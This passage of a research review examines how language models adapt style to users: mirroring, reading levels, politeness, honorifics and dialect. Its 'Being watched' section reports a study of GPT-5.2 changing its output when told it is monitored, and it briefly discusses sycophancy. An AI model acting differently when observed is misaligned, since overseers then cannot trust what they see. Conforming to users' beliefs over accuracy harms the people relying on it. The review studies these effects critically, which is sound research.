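Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, found a similar asymmetry for GPT-4o in 1,319 longer English conversations from WildChat. They compared the mix of function words in each turn with that in the other side's previous turn and in a random turn from another conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's turns were 0.068 closer to its own user's turns than to a random user's. For users, the difference was 0.037. The similarity to Blevins's figures is a coincidence, since the scales are different.

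GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, where the difference was 0.171, then adapted less, at a steady level. A first message often contains the whole task, sometimes with a long text pasted in, giving the model a lot to respond to. Users adapted less at first and gradually moved closer to GPT-4o, but only in their use of words such as "I" and "you". The change was so small that similarity rose in only 50.2 per cent of conversations. Blevins found no consistent change during conversations for either side.

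Chen and colleagues also analysed 500 telephone calls between strangers and found that people's function words were less similar to their partner's than to a random speaker's. This may be because one person tells a story while the other mostly listens, and the two roles require different words. The calls are only loosely comparable to conversations with GPT-4o, because people take much shorter turns on the telephone than when writing to a chatbot.

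### Why some studies find little mirroring

Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, also used WildChat but seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had average style matching scores of about 0.68 with their users. In a second collection, with 25 models from 2023 or earlier, the averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. Durandard and colleagues judged these scores low because the documentation for the LIWC dictionary gives 0.83 to 0.94 as the usual range for conversations.

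Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Suppose that prepositions make up 5 per cent of one user's words and 7 per cent of another's, and that the model answers them with 10 and 11 per cent. The model uses more prepositions with the user who uses more, so a test for adaptation gives a positive result. But its style matching scores are only 0.67 and 0.78, because it uses far more prepositions than either user. Blevins's score detects the adaptation, while the score that Durandard and colleagues used shows the remaining difference.

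Negation had the highest directional score of all the function words for ChatGPT in Blevins's English data, but usually the lowest style matching score in the tests by Durandard and colleagues. Negations are rare, so a small difference in how often the user and the model use them lowers the matching score a lot, even if the model reliably negates after its user does.

The comparison is also limited because the human range of 0.83 to 0.94 comes from other conversations, not from people answering the messages in WildChat. A person asked to fix a page of computer code might also score 0.68. Blevins and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing each model with the person it replaced, but their dialogues were much less like the requests that chatbots receive.

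Durandard and colleagues also tested the effect of the task. When they asked models to continue 571 excerpts from novels, the scores rose to around 0.8. They used different models than in the chats, but the task probably explains most of the rise. A continuation of a novel should keep to its style, while a helpful answer to a rambling message may need to be concise and orderly. Blevins and colleagues had also asked models to continue a text, which may have encouraged mirroring.

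Larger models didn't mirror more in either study. In the novel task, the larger models in some families even scored slightly lower.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes 148,484 human-AI conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that meaning converged in about 77 per cent of cases and language diverged in about 57 per cent, with the AI doing more of the adapting. The abstract doesn't name the models or define the measures, so its percentages are hard to compare with other results.

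Convergence in meaning may require little more than staying on the subject. In Eberstadt's data, the replies of all 16 models were closer in meaning to the previous turn than the human replies were, even where their grammar overlapped with it no more than the human replies' grammar did. Divergence in language does not show that a model ignores its user, since the strangers on the telephone also differed in their function words. In Blevins's Chinese conversations, ChatGPT still adapted to its users more than they adapted to it.

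### Priming or social adjustment

People become more likely to use a word or construction soon after they come across it, whether or not they want anyone's approval. Psychologists call this priming. Kandra and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in a language model, where the user's wording can make similar wording more likely. The effect could last longer in a model than in people, because people soon forget how someone phrased things, while the model still has the exact text of the earlier conversation.

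Blevins and colleagues trace the tendency to the base model's training. Documents often have a single author and a consistent style, so a model that learns to predict them also learns to continue in whatever style it finds.

The other explanation is that models adjust for social reasons, as accommodation theory says people do. A model doesn't need approval, but post-training could have a similar effect. If the people who judge answers prefer those that sound like themselves, training on their judgements will reward an assistant for mirroring its users. Eberstadt raises this as a possibility.

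Priming fits the evidence better than the idea that post-training rewards a matching style. Base models haven't gone through post-training, yet on most measures of style they mirror at least as much as instruction-tuned models. In all 16 of Eberstadt's models, the real previous turn also had its largest effect on the reuse of rare grammar rules. Priming in people shows the same pattern, although rare rules may also go with particular topics. Instruction tuning increased the repetition of names and the closeness in meaning to the previous turn, but rewards for answering the question could produce both without any preference for a matching style.

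None of these experiments rules out social adjustment, because none kept the user's wording constant while changing what the model was told about the user. If a model changed its style when only the description of the user changed, priming by the user's wording could not explain it. The Thai speakers similarly responded to what they believed about their listener.

Chen and colleagues favour a social explanation for why GPT-4o users' wording moved closer to the model's. They argue that priming should affect articles and prepositions as well as pronouns, but users moved closer over time only in their use of "I" and "you". They accept that priming could be stronger for socially important words. The topic could also contribute, because the random turns they used for comparison came from conversations about other things. In a role-play, for instance, both sides might use "I" and "you" more as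 the story develops.

### What mirroring does to users

Durandard and colleagues cite research in which co-workers with similar language styles liked each other more and couples with similar styles stayed together longer. But people may start to talk alike because they get on well, so these findings don't show that a chatbot would gain anyone's trust by mirroring them.

Durandard and colleagues nevertheless looked for ways to increase style matching in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from 2024. They told it how the score works and asked it to score as high as possible, which raised its average score from 0.64 to 0.67. Adjusting the probabilities of function words while the model wrote raised the average to 0.71. They measured the scores and the fluency of the text, but not how users reacted.

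In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) measured how users reacted to a chatbot's tone. Participants had to find an embassy on a map using directions from a ChatGPT-based chatbot that was either friendly and encouraging or brief and direct. Those who used the friendly version were more satisfied with the communication and found the embassy more often. But that version also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes added remarks about landmarks, so its tone may not be what helped them. A third group, which had written step-by-step instructions instead of a chatbot, did best. Each chatbot used the same style with everyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether people prefer a chatbot that sounds like them.

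Blevins and colleagues expect human-like adaptation to make users trust a model more, even when the model is unreliable. They base this partly on research into sycophancy, which *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tendency to conform to users' beliefs instead of giving accurate information. In the studies Blevins and colleagues cite, noticing sycophancy could lower users' trust, while users who didn't notice it often relied too much on the model. But those studies concern agreement, and mirrored wording may not have the same effect.

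Linguists also use "accommodation" to mean accepting what another person takes for granted, which is different from matching that person's style. For example, a user who asks which herbal tea to take instead of insulin assumes that a tea can replace it. If a model recommends one, it accommodates that dangerous assumption, even if it answers in stiff medical prose. Another model might correct the assumption while matching the user's style, by explaining in the user's own slang that no tea can replace insulin.

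The two might still reinforce each other. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that mirrored language, sycophancy and highly personalised answers may together help to build up delusions in some users. On mirroring, they draw on the experiments by Blevins and colleagues, in which models continued existing dialogues and no users took part. Those experiments can support the claim that models mirror language, but not the claim that mirroring contributes to delusions.

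## Writing for a described reader: knowledge, education and politeness

When a user asks for a letter to a landlord or a leaflet for ten-year-olds, the model has a description of the reader but none of the reader's own writing to mirror. Researchers can then keep the request the same and change only what it says about the reader, which the mirroring experiments did not do. Models change their writing in these tests, usually in the direction a person would. They are worse at judging how much to change it, and they often make too little distinction between similar readers. The newest model in these studies, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the results may not hold for models of late 2026.

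### What the reader already knows

In 1987, the psychologists Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark studied how New Yorkers described pictures of their city. The New Yorkers used names such as "Citicorp Building" with listeners who knew the city, and longer descriptions of the same place, such as "the building with the slanted roof", with listeners who didn't.

Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, tried a similar task with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5, released in 2023 and 2024. The user asked for descriptions of 80 photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco, and claimed either to live and work in the city or to live in an isolated region outside the US and never to have been abroad. In two further versions, the user wanted to retell the description to other people or to draw the scene from it. The table shows the average number of words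 in descriptions for a user who knew the city and for one who didn't.

| Model | Describe | Describe for retelling | Describe for drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 / 88 | 94 / 110 | 159 / 161 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 126 / 165 | 202 / 244 | 284 / 295 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51 / 64 | 61 / 79 | 120 / 123 |

The models also used fewer names for the user who didn't know the city. In the plain descriptions, proper nouns made up 3 to 4 per cent of the words for the resident and 1 to 2 per cent for the stranger. The gap widened when the user wanted to retell the description, with GPT-4o using 4.4 per cent for the resident and 0.3 per cent for the stranger. It narrowed when the user wanted to draw, and only GPT-4 Turbo still wrote reliably more for the stranger. A person might well do the same, since someone drawing a building needs to know where its windows are whether or not they recognise its name.

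However, only the resident named the city. This told the models which city the photograph showed, and seeing one place name could have made them more likely to use others. If both users had mentioned New York, one as their home and the other as somewhere they had never been, it would be clearer how much of the difference came from what the reader knew.

People also adapt to what a listener has learned during a conversation. A speaker identifying an abstract shape for a listener may first describe it as a person who seems to be dancing, with their arms out to the left. By the third round, the speaker can just say "the dancer", because both people know what it refers to.

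Ryskin and colleagues looked for the same shortening in GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They showed each model five pictures in a row, then the same five in two new orders, and asked about the arrangement each time. When the user's messages were friendly and became shorter, GPT-4o's answers shrank by about 40 tokens from the first turn to the second, and GPT-4 Turbo's by 68. When the user's later messages stayed long, GPT-4 Turbo's answers shrank by only 34 tokens and GPT-4o's hardly at all. With 16 pictures and long messages throughout, GPT-4o's second answer was about 34 tokens longer than its first.

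Common ground can't explain this. The models had seen the same pictures whether the messages were long or short, so if they had shortened their answers because the pictures already had agreed names, they should have done so in both cases. Ryskin and colleagues think the models were mostly responding to surface features of the messages, much as the Gemma and Llama models in Blevins and colleagues' tests matched the length of the previous turn. Speaking takes effort, which gives people a reason to be brief that a model lacks, but a model can still learn to shorten its answers from its training text or from the rewards in post-training.

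The user also asked for more in the longer messages. In the third message of the short version, the user asked only whether the arrangement had changed, which takes one word to answer, while in the long version the user asked the model to explain how. The models may simply have given longer answers because the question was bigger, which wouldn't require them to keep track of what the user knew either. Nobody has yet checked whether people would also keep their descriptions long for a partner who wrote long messages.

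### Education and age

A description of a reader often includes only a fact such as their age or education, not what they know. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) write what a doctor would say to a patient who is about to learn a diagnosis. Each prompt gave one of 156 combinations of the patient's age, gender, education, region of origin, disease and outlook. None of the prompts named a reading level, so the models had to infer one.

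The speeches scored roughly grade 9 to 13 on five readability formulas. The usual recommendation for public health material is grade 6 to 8, and some US health bodies advise grade 6 or lower. However, nearly two thirds of the imaginary patients had a university or medical degree and could probably cope with a harder text. For patients with a high school diploma or less, Claude's speeches averaged grade 6.8 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, within the recommended range, and GPT-4o's averaged 8.3, just above it. For patients with a medical degree, the averages were 12.1 for Claude and 11.2 for GPT-4o.

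Those two averages probably overstate how well the models adapted to education. The lowest education group included all the children, who made up 12 of its 60 prompts, and simple language for an eight-year-old lowers the group's average. Adults who had left school at 18 probably got harder speeches than the figures suggest.

The effect of age is less clear. The speeches written for children were the easiest, those for adults under 50 were the hardest, and those for older patients were in between. But the only adults under 50 were 30-year-olds with obesity, while the patients over 65 had cancer, Alzheimer's disease or heart disease, so the difference could come from the diagnosis. If the models did simplify their language because a patient was 75, many 75-year-olds would find it patronising.

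Education also seemed to affect warmth. Yao and colleagues had both models rate each speech for empathy with the patient's feelings, and the speeches for patients with medical degrees scored lowest. A doctor who learns that she has pancreatic cancer may understand the technical terms and still need comforting. But the two models' ratings agreed poorly (the correlation was below 0.5), so the finding needs confirmation from human readers.

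### Asking for a reading level

A user who knows the reader can name a reading level so that the model doesn't have to guess. In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) put 533 common health questions to 25 models released between 2023 and 2025, and asked for answers at grade 6 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, without medical terms.

When asked to write at a grade 6 level, 15 to 18 of the 25 models averaged below it, depending on the type of question, although Qiu and colleagues write that the models often overshot it. GPT-4o's averages ranged from 4.3 to 5.6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the exceptions, averaged 7.7 to 9.4. In the other task, which specified no level, GPT-4o wrote at grade 8.3 for the least educated patients. The tasks differ, but GPT-4o's usual medical prose seems a little too hard for the general public, and a request for grade 6 seems to make it simpler than the user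 wanted.

In another test, four open models had to write at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. Their text got harder as the target rose but stayed below it, especially at the higher grades. They were also poor at recognising text of high school or college difficulty. A grade level is an odd target for any writer, since few teachers could hit grade 9 without running a readability formula on a draft.

Text that is too simple can leave out things the reader needs. Qiu and colleagues trained some models further, rewarding them for writing near a grade 6 level and avoiding medical terms. When Llama 3.1 8B gave health advice, medical terms made up 2.7 per cent of its words if it was simply asked for plain language, and 1.4 per cent after this training. Accuracy, tested by having another model answer multiple-choice questions from the replies, fell from 73 to 65 per cent. In one case, a trained model named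 statins as a treatment for high cholesterol but covered the other kinds of drug in one vague sentence, so a patient taking one of those could no longer find it in the answer.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether models could infer a suitable level from the question alone. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in versions that required more medical knowledge, then asked the models to sort the versions by difficulty. The models were bad at identifying the hardest versions. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could judge its reader, because a nurse and a newly diagnosed patient might ask the same question about insulin in the same words.

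### Five versions of one answer

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested finer distinctions between readers on more recent models, all from the second half of 2025. They gave each model 98 scientific questions, each with an expert's written answer, and asked for five versions of each answer, written for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. They repeated the test with five readers who were further apart: a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert.

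They measured jargon as the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar words, and information as the number of separate facts. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at all four steps from the least to the most advanced reader.

| Model | Jargon, student to senior researcher | Jargon, child to expert | Information, student to senior researcher | Information, child to expert |
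|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1 | 18.4 | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3 | 26.5 | 14.3 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.7 | 60.2 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning before it answers | 45.9 | 79.6 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 46.9 | 24.5 | 36.7 |

These figures are better than they look. GPT-5.1's 51 per cent for information is well above chance, because five versions in random order would rise at all four steps less than 1 per cent of the time. Panigrahi and August call it close to chance, but 50 per cent is the chance level for a single step, not for all four.

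The models also did much better at some steps than at others. Between the college student and the junior PhD student, jargon rose for 88 to 100 per cent of questions. Between the postdoctoral researcher and the senior researcher, GPT-5.1 raised it for only 28 per cent, and it usually gave the senior researcher slightly plainer text. This may not be a mistake, since a professor reading outside her field may want less jargon than a postdoctoral researcher who works in it. Many human writers wouldn't distinguish between the two readers either, though Panigrahi and August didn't test this. The child-to-expert version is a fairer test, and there Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the order of jargon right for four questions in five when it reasoned first.

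Length rose more reliably than jargon or information, but longer text isn't always harder. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the term "meta-reason" for the senior PhD student but added an explanation of it for the postdoctoral researcher, who was supposed to need less help.

Before testing the models, Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly researchers, a chat window with a slider for choosing among five versions of each answer, all written by GPT-5 mini. Thirteen liked having the control, although ten wanted the versions to differ more. With a slider, the model doesn't have to pick the right version, because readers can change it themselves. This works when the user is also the reader, but the recipient of an email gets only one version.

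### Politeness in feedback

Politeness depends on the relationship between two people, which a prompt may barely describe. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) studied politeness in feedback on performances and creative work in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. In a typical scenario, Bob has given a presentation and asks John, who knows a lot about presentations, how it went. The prompt states John's real opinion, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and whether he wants to be informative, to make Bob feel good, or both.

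At first, John could choose from only eight answers, each combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". People had done the same task in an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2020). Those participants preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when a performance deserved no hearts and the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind.

Zhao and Hawkins used a rank correlation to compare how often each model and the human participants chose each answer. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The models date from late 2023 and 2024.

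| Model | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.66 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.17 |

Zhao and Hawkins attribute the differences mainly to size. But the smallest models often failed to answer in the required form, so their scores may be weak evidence about politeness, and size doesn't obviously explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low score. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.66, so a large model can learn most of this pattern just by predicting text.

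People's choices were spread over several answers, but even the best models usually repeated one answer nearly every time, including when the prompt varied the speaker's job and background. These models also softened bad news too readily. When the goal was to be informative about a poor performance, people often said it "was bad", but the models sometimes chose something gentler.

In a second experiment, the speaker could say anything. Zhao and Hawkins collected replies from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and told the models to keep their replies short. Another 156 people each compared a human reply with a model's reply in four scenarios, and chose the model's reply 66 per cent of the time. The figure was 72 per cent when the speaker's goal was to be informative and 58 per cent when the scenario stated no goal.

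The models' replies also fitted the stated goals more clearly than people's. The evaluators compared two replies from the same source, one written for the stated goal and one for a different goal. They preferred the reply written for the stated goal 75 per cent of the time when models wrote both, and 66 per cent when people did.

Zhao and Hawkins then examined the kinds of politeness in the replies. Two later models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled the replies, and people checked and corrected the labels. Both people and models used more positive politeness, such as compliments, for better performances. People used less negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness, when they had something good to say, but the models kept using it. The models also used more formal words, such as "fabulous" and "excellent" where people tended to write "awesome" and "great".

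### Why people may prefer the wrong tone

Unlike Bob, the evaluators read two short replies side by side, with no history between the speakers and nothing at stake. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the evaluators paid too little attention to the hearts and goals and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. But they can't have ignored the hearts altogether, because when both replies came from models and one was written for a different number of hearts, they chose the reply written for the right number 76 per cent of the time.

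But Bob hears only one reply, and he compares it with how John normally talks. If John usually says "that was awesome!", a reply like "I thought it was excellent overall, and I wonder whether the ending might be slightly shorter" could leave Bob wondering what John didn't like. Zhao and Hawkins warn that people may take hedged praise as less positive than the speaker meant. They didn't test this, and doing so would take an experiment in which the person receiving the feedback says how well they think they did.

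The right tone is also hard to determine, because in Brown and Levinson's formula the care a remark needs depends partly on social distance and power, and the scenarios specify neither. If John is Bob's friend, the hedging is out of place, but if Bob is John's boss, it may be wise. The experiment shows that the models wrote as if the relationship were more distant than people took it to be, but not that the models were wrong in every case.

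The replies that evaluators preferred did not differ significantly from those they rejected in their mix of politeness strategies, so the extra hedging seems to have had little effect on their choices. A developer who relied on such comparisons to improve a model would miss the problem and have no reason to reduce the hedging. Excess hedging is even harder to spot in a workplace email, because the recipient never sees an alternative.

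Models can pick up some of the relationship from a person's role. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025 answer emails to a university librarian. The emails used the same few templates with different names, and each ended with a label such as "undergraduate student" or "faculty". The formality, politeness and specialist vocabulary of the replies all varied with the label.

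The people in different roles wrote the same way, so the models must have responded to the role itself. This is presumably because their training text contains many letters to professors and many to students. Names had much less effect. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to guess the sender's race or ethnicity from the reply, and none beat chance by more than 2.3 percentage points.

### When grammar forces a choice

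A Korean verb ending has to show the speaker's relationship to the listener, which an English speaker can often leave vague. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech levels, two of which are going out of use. The English sentence "I'm going" works for a friend, a customer or a judge, but in Korean it is *gamnida* in the formal polite level (*hapsyo*), *gayo* in the everyday polite level (*haeyo*) and *ga* in the familiar level (*hae*). A model that writes a Korean email for a user has to choose a level, even if the prompt says only "my manager".

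In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as in-car assistants for Korean drivers. They told each model which of these three levels to use and checked whether it did. The models were generally polite but often mixed up *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. This is a real fault for a carmaker that wants its assistant to sound consistent, and a driver would hear it in almost every sentence.

Models also had trouble judging the levels. Jeong and colleagues found that models judging alone agreed with human annotators in 69 per cent of cases. Adding a program that checked the verb endings raised this to 94 per cent. GPT-5 mini's agreement on *hapsyo* rose by 52 percentage points.

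Hindi and Bengali also mark respect for the person being talked about. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in Hindi if the speaker shows her respect and *vaha chikitsak hai* if not. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared these forms in 10,000 Wikipedia articles per language with text from GPT-4o and five smaller models.

Hindi Wikipedia articles about men used respectful forms 4.5 times as often as plain ones, and articles about women only 2.1 times as often. The gap was smaller in Bengali, at 7.4 for men and 5.5 for women. A model trained on such text could learn to write less respectfully about women. The models' choices also depended on the language, on whether the prompt gave a name, and on whether they wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali or translated their own English, so they didn't simply reproduce Wikipedia's habits. When GPT-4o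 translated its English descriptions of named people into Hindi, it used respectful forms in only 56 per cent of cases, against at least 78 per cent of Hindi Wikipedia articles. The English text doesn't mark respect in this way, so the model had to add it.

There may be no single correct answer to compare the models with, since native speakers in a small survey by Mukherjee and colleagues chose different forms for the same people. GPT-4o also labelled most of the data, and it agreed with human annotators only 85 per cent of the time on a sample of Bengali articles.

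Neither study tests whether a model can choose the right politeness level for the recipient when it writes a user's Korean or Hindi email. Jeong and colleagues told the model which level to use, and Mukherjee and colleagues looked only at forms for a third person. A better test would describe the same recipient as a close friend, a new client or a former teacher, ask for the same message each time, and have native speakers judge the verb endings.

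### Being watched

Bell's theory also covers people who listen without being addressed. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates about whether AI is conscious, each between four copies of GPT-5.2. The copies addressed each other, but their instructions varied who else was there: university researchers who monitored and evaluated the debate, unnamed monitors, an automated AI monitor, researchers who were the intended audience but weren't monitoring, or nobody.

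The messages were longest when researchers were the audience but weren't monitoring, averaging 1,239 characters compared with 1,198 to 1,208 in the other conditions. The difference is statistically clear but amounts to about six words per message. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. From the first round to the last, this ratio rose by 25 per cent when university researchers were monitoring, 21 per cent when nobody was watching and 18 per cent when researchers were only the audience. Only the difference between 25 and 18 per cent was statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a contrast in vocabulary between watched and unwatched models, although the paper's title suggests one.

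Covas and Hidalgo Toledo interpret the results as strategic action, in which the model adjusts its style to how it expects others to receive the message. They don't claim that the model is conscious or has intentions. They also argue that human monitors have a stronger effect than an AI monitor, but the 22 per cent rise under the AI monitor did not differ significantly from the rise in any other condition.

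Each condition also used only one set of instructions, so the effects could come from particular phrases. The words "intended audience", for instance, might prompt a model to give slightly fuller explanations whoever the audience is. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, because the vocabulary averages were almost identical when Covas and Hidalgo Toledo repeated four of the conditions with the same instructions.

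## Social class and dialect: whose style models reproduce

Models readily reuse a user's words but are much worse at writing in the style of a social class or a dialect. When a prompt names the class or dialect, they often exaggerate the style. This matters when a model continues a community's own writing, which should sound like that community, but it may matter less when the model answers one of the community's members. The newest models in these studies date from the second half of 2025, so the results don't cover models from late 2026.

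### Completing posts by richer and poorer writers

In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adopt the style associated with a writer's socioeconomic status, which depends mainly on income, education and occupation. They collected 3,677 Reddit posts and the captions of 1,094 YouTube videos. For lower status, they chose forums such as r/povertyfinance and r/Frugal, and first-person videos found with searches like "food bank haul". Rich people seldom discuss their own wealth, so for upper status they relied mostly on content about hobbies such as golf, sailing and opera. To exclude occasional visitors, they kept only Reddit users who had posted or commented at least ten times across at least three of the chosen forums.

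Each model received the first 25 words of a text and wrote the rest, which the researchers compared with what the person had written. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5 and the open models Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 30B. The first of three prompts asked only for a completion. The second also asked for "the same style, tone, and diction", and the third added that the writer had a lower or upper socioeconomic status.

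The comparison used 94 measures. Of these, 67 are Biber's features, and the rest cover parts of speech, length and a few properties such as concreteness, which is the average rating of a text's words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). On Reddit, 31 of the 94 measures differed significantly between the two groups of human writers. The table shows how upper-status texts differed from lower-status ones on some of these.

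| Measure | People | Models, class not named | Models, class named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Longer words | Hardly any difference | Longer words, with a bigger gap than people's |
| Pronouns, verbs, adverbs | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer, with a bigger gap |
| Concreteness | More abstract | Slightly more abstract | More abstract, with a bigger gap |
| Text length | Shorter | Longer (Mistral and Qwen) | Longer, with a bigger gap (Mistral and Qwen) |
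| Words used only once | Fewer | Hardly any difference | More (Mistral and Qwen) |

Pronouns were among the models' better results, but getting them right may take little sensitivity to class. A post that opens with "I can't make rent and I don't know who to ask" begins a first-person story, so any sensible continuation will contain plenty of pronouns. Word length depends less on how a post begins, and the models used words of much the same length for both groups until the prompt named the class. All four models then used shorter words than the lower-status writers and longer words than the upper-status ones.

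The second prompt, which asked for the same style, gave nearly the same results as the first, so the models either couldn't detect the style in 25 words or couldn't maintain it.

Text length shows the opposite error. The dataset's totals give an average of 159 tokens for lower-status Reddit posts and 135 for upper-status ones. But Mistral and Qwen wrote more for the upper-status openings, especially when the prompt named the class. For both groups, Gemma and GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as people did. Models may associate wealth with having a lot to say, but the experiment doesn't test why the difference reversed.

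The YouTube captions gave similarly mixed results. The models correctly used fewer indefinite pronouns, such as "someone", for the upper-status speakers. But they reversed the differences found between the groups in people's use of contractions and of prepositions at the end of a clause ("the shop I went to").

### Class or topic

Bassignana and colleagues had no direct information about anyone's income or education. They used forum topics instead, which are an uncertain guide. Their upper-status forums include r/tennis, r/Hunting and r/literature, whose members need not be rich. A stable hand might post in r/Horses, and a well-paid man might post in r/frugalmalefashion.

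They argue that structural features such as pronouns don't depend on what a text is about, which seems doubtful. People often ask for help in a forum about poverty and compare equipment in one about golf. A request for help will usually contain more verbs and more uses of "I" than a comparison of golf clubs, whatever the writer earns. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore come from register rather than class.

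Bassignana and colleagues checked their grouping against earlier research, which found that people with higher incomes write text that is harder to read. The Reddit posts fit this pattern by a small margin, with an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 7.04 for the lower-status group and 7.18 for the upper. The difference is statistically significant, but adding about one word to every third sentence would produce it. On YouTube, the lower-status captions had the higher grade, 4.61 against 4.21, though this difference was not significant. The only readability measure that differed significantly there rated the upper-status captions as slightly easier. Bassignana and colleagues point out that these formulas are meant for writing and may not suit speech.

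If the human groups differ this little, a model could miss most of the differences and still write a post that regular members would accept, but nobody asked members whether they would accept the models' posts. Nobody tested how well a person could continue a stranger's post from 25 words either, so it isn't clear that the models did worse than people would.

Bassignana and colleagues also conclude that models imitate upper-status style more effectively. They base this on a further test with only Gemma 3 and the Reddit posts, in which they lengthened the opening from 20 to 80 words. For each feature, they divided the model's rate by the human rate and took the logarithm, ignoring its sign, so using a feature twice as often as people counts as the same error as using it half as often. The average error changed little as the openings got longer, but at 80 words it was smaller for the upper-status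 posts. This is a reason to test other models, but it can't support a claim about models in general.

The study opens by observing that people adjust their style to their audience, but its task was to continue someone's text in that person's own voice. Even the third prompt described the writer, not the reader. The results therefore don't show how GPT-5 would answer a poorer user, and they only weakly support the warning that such users will get worse service.

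The evidence supports a stronger conclusion about researchers who use models in place of human participants. To have a model answer a survey as a poor person, they would have to name the class, and when the class was named, the models exaggerated and reversed real differences.

Naming a group has a similar effect in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested which adjectives models associated with dialect speakers and what decisions the models made about those speakers. The models were biased against people who wrote in a dialect such as Bavarian, and more biased when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker.

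### Replies to speakers of other varieties

The evidence is clearer for dialect than for class, because linguists have described the grammar of many varieties and native speakers can judge the results. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. The researchers counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The table shows the count in the replies as a percentage of the count in the messages.

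| Variety | Features retained |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The British figure is misleading because most of the British features that survived, such as the "-s" in "that helps", are also standard in American English. A model that always wrote American English would therefore score well on both dialects. Spelling distinguishes the two better. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45 per cent of the British messages but only about 5 per cent of the replies. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a similar observation that ChatGPT often returned to American norms even after a request for British English.

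Native speakers of each variety also rated the replies to it on five-point scales. They rated replies to the eight non-standard varieties 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping and 15 per cent more condescending than replies to the two standard varieties. However, the messages came from different sources, including private letters, tweets, text messages and Reddit posts, and different people rated the replies to each variety. Part of the gap could therefore come from what the messages were about or how strictly each group judged.

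GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 or earlier, but De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They used 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews in which an African American interviewer talked with someone they knew well. The models first had to find five features of African American English, including the habitual "be" of "he be walking to school", meaning that he does so regularly. The models then had to write the next turn from a one-line summary of its content and a prompt that didn't mention dialect.

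Gemini was good at finding the features when it reasoned before answering. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was as high as 0.91 out of 1. But it seldom used the features. At least one appeared in 5.0 per cent of Gemini's turns with reasoning, 7.1 per cent of its turns without reasoning and 7.5 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's turns, compared with 14 per cent of the real speakers' turns.

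The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so the true rate could plausibly be about 8 to 22 per cent, and the models' shortfall may be smaller than it looks. The summaries may also have contributed to the shortfall. The example summary that De Timmerman and colleagues give is in standard English, and a model that reuses wording from its prompt would reproduce that standard wording. They suspect that reasoning lowered the rate because models learn to reason from mathematics and programming problems, which are usually written in standard language.

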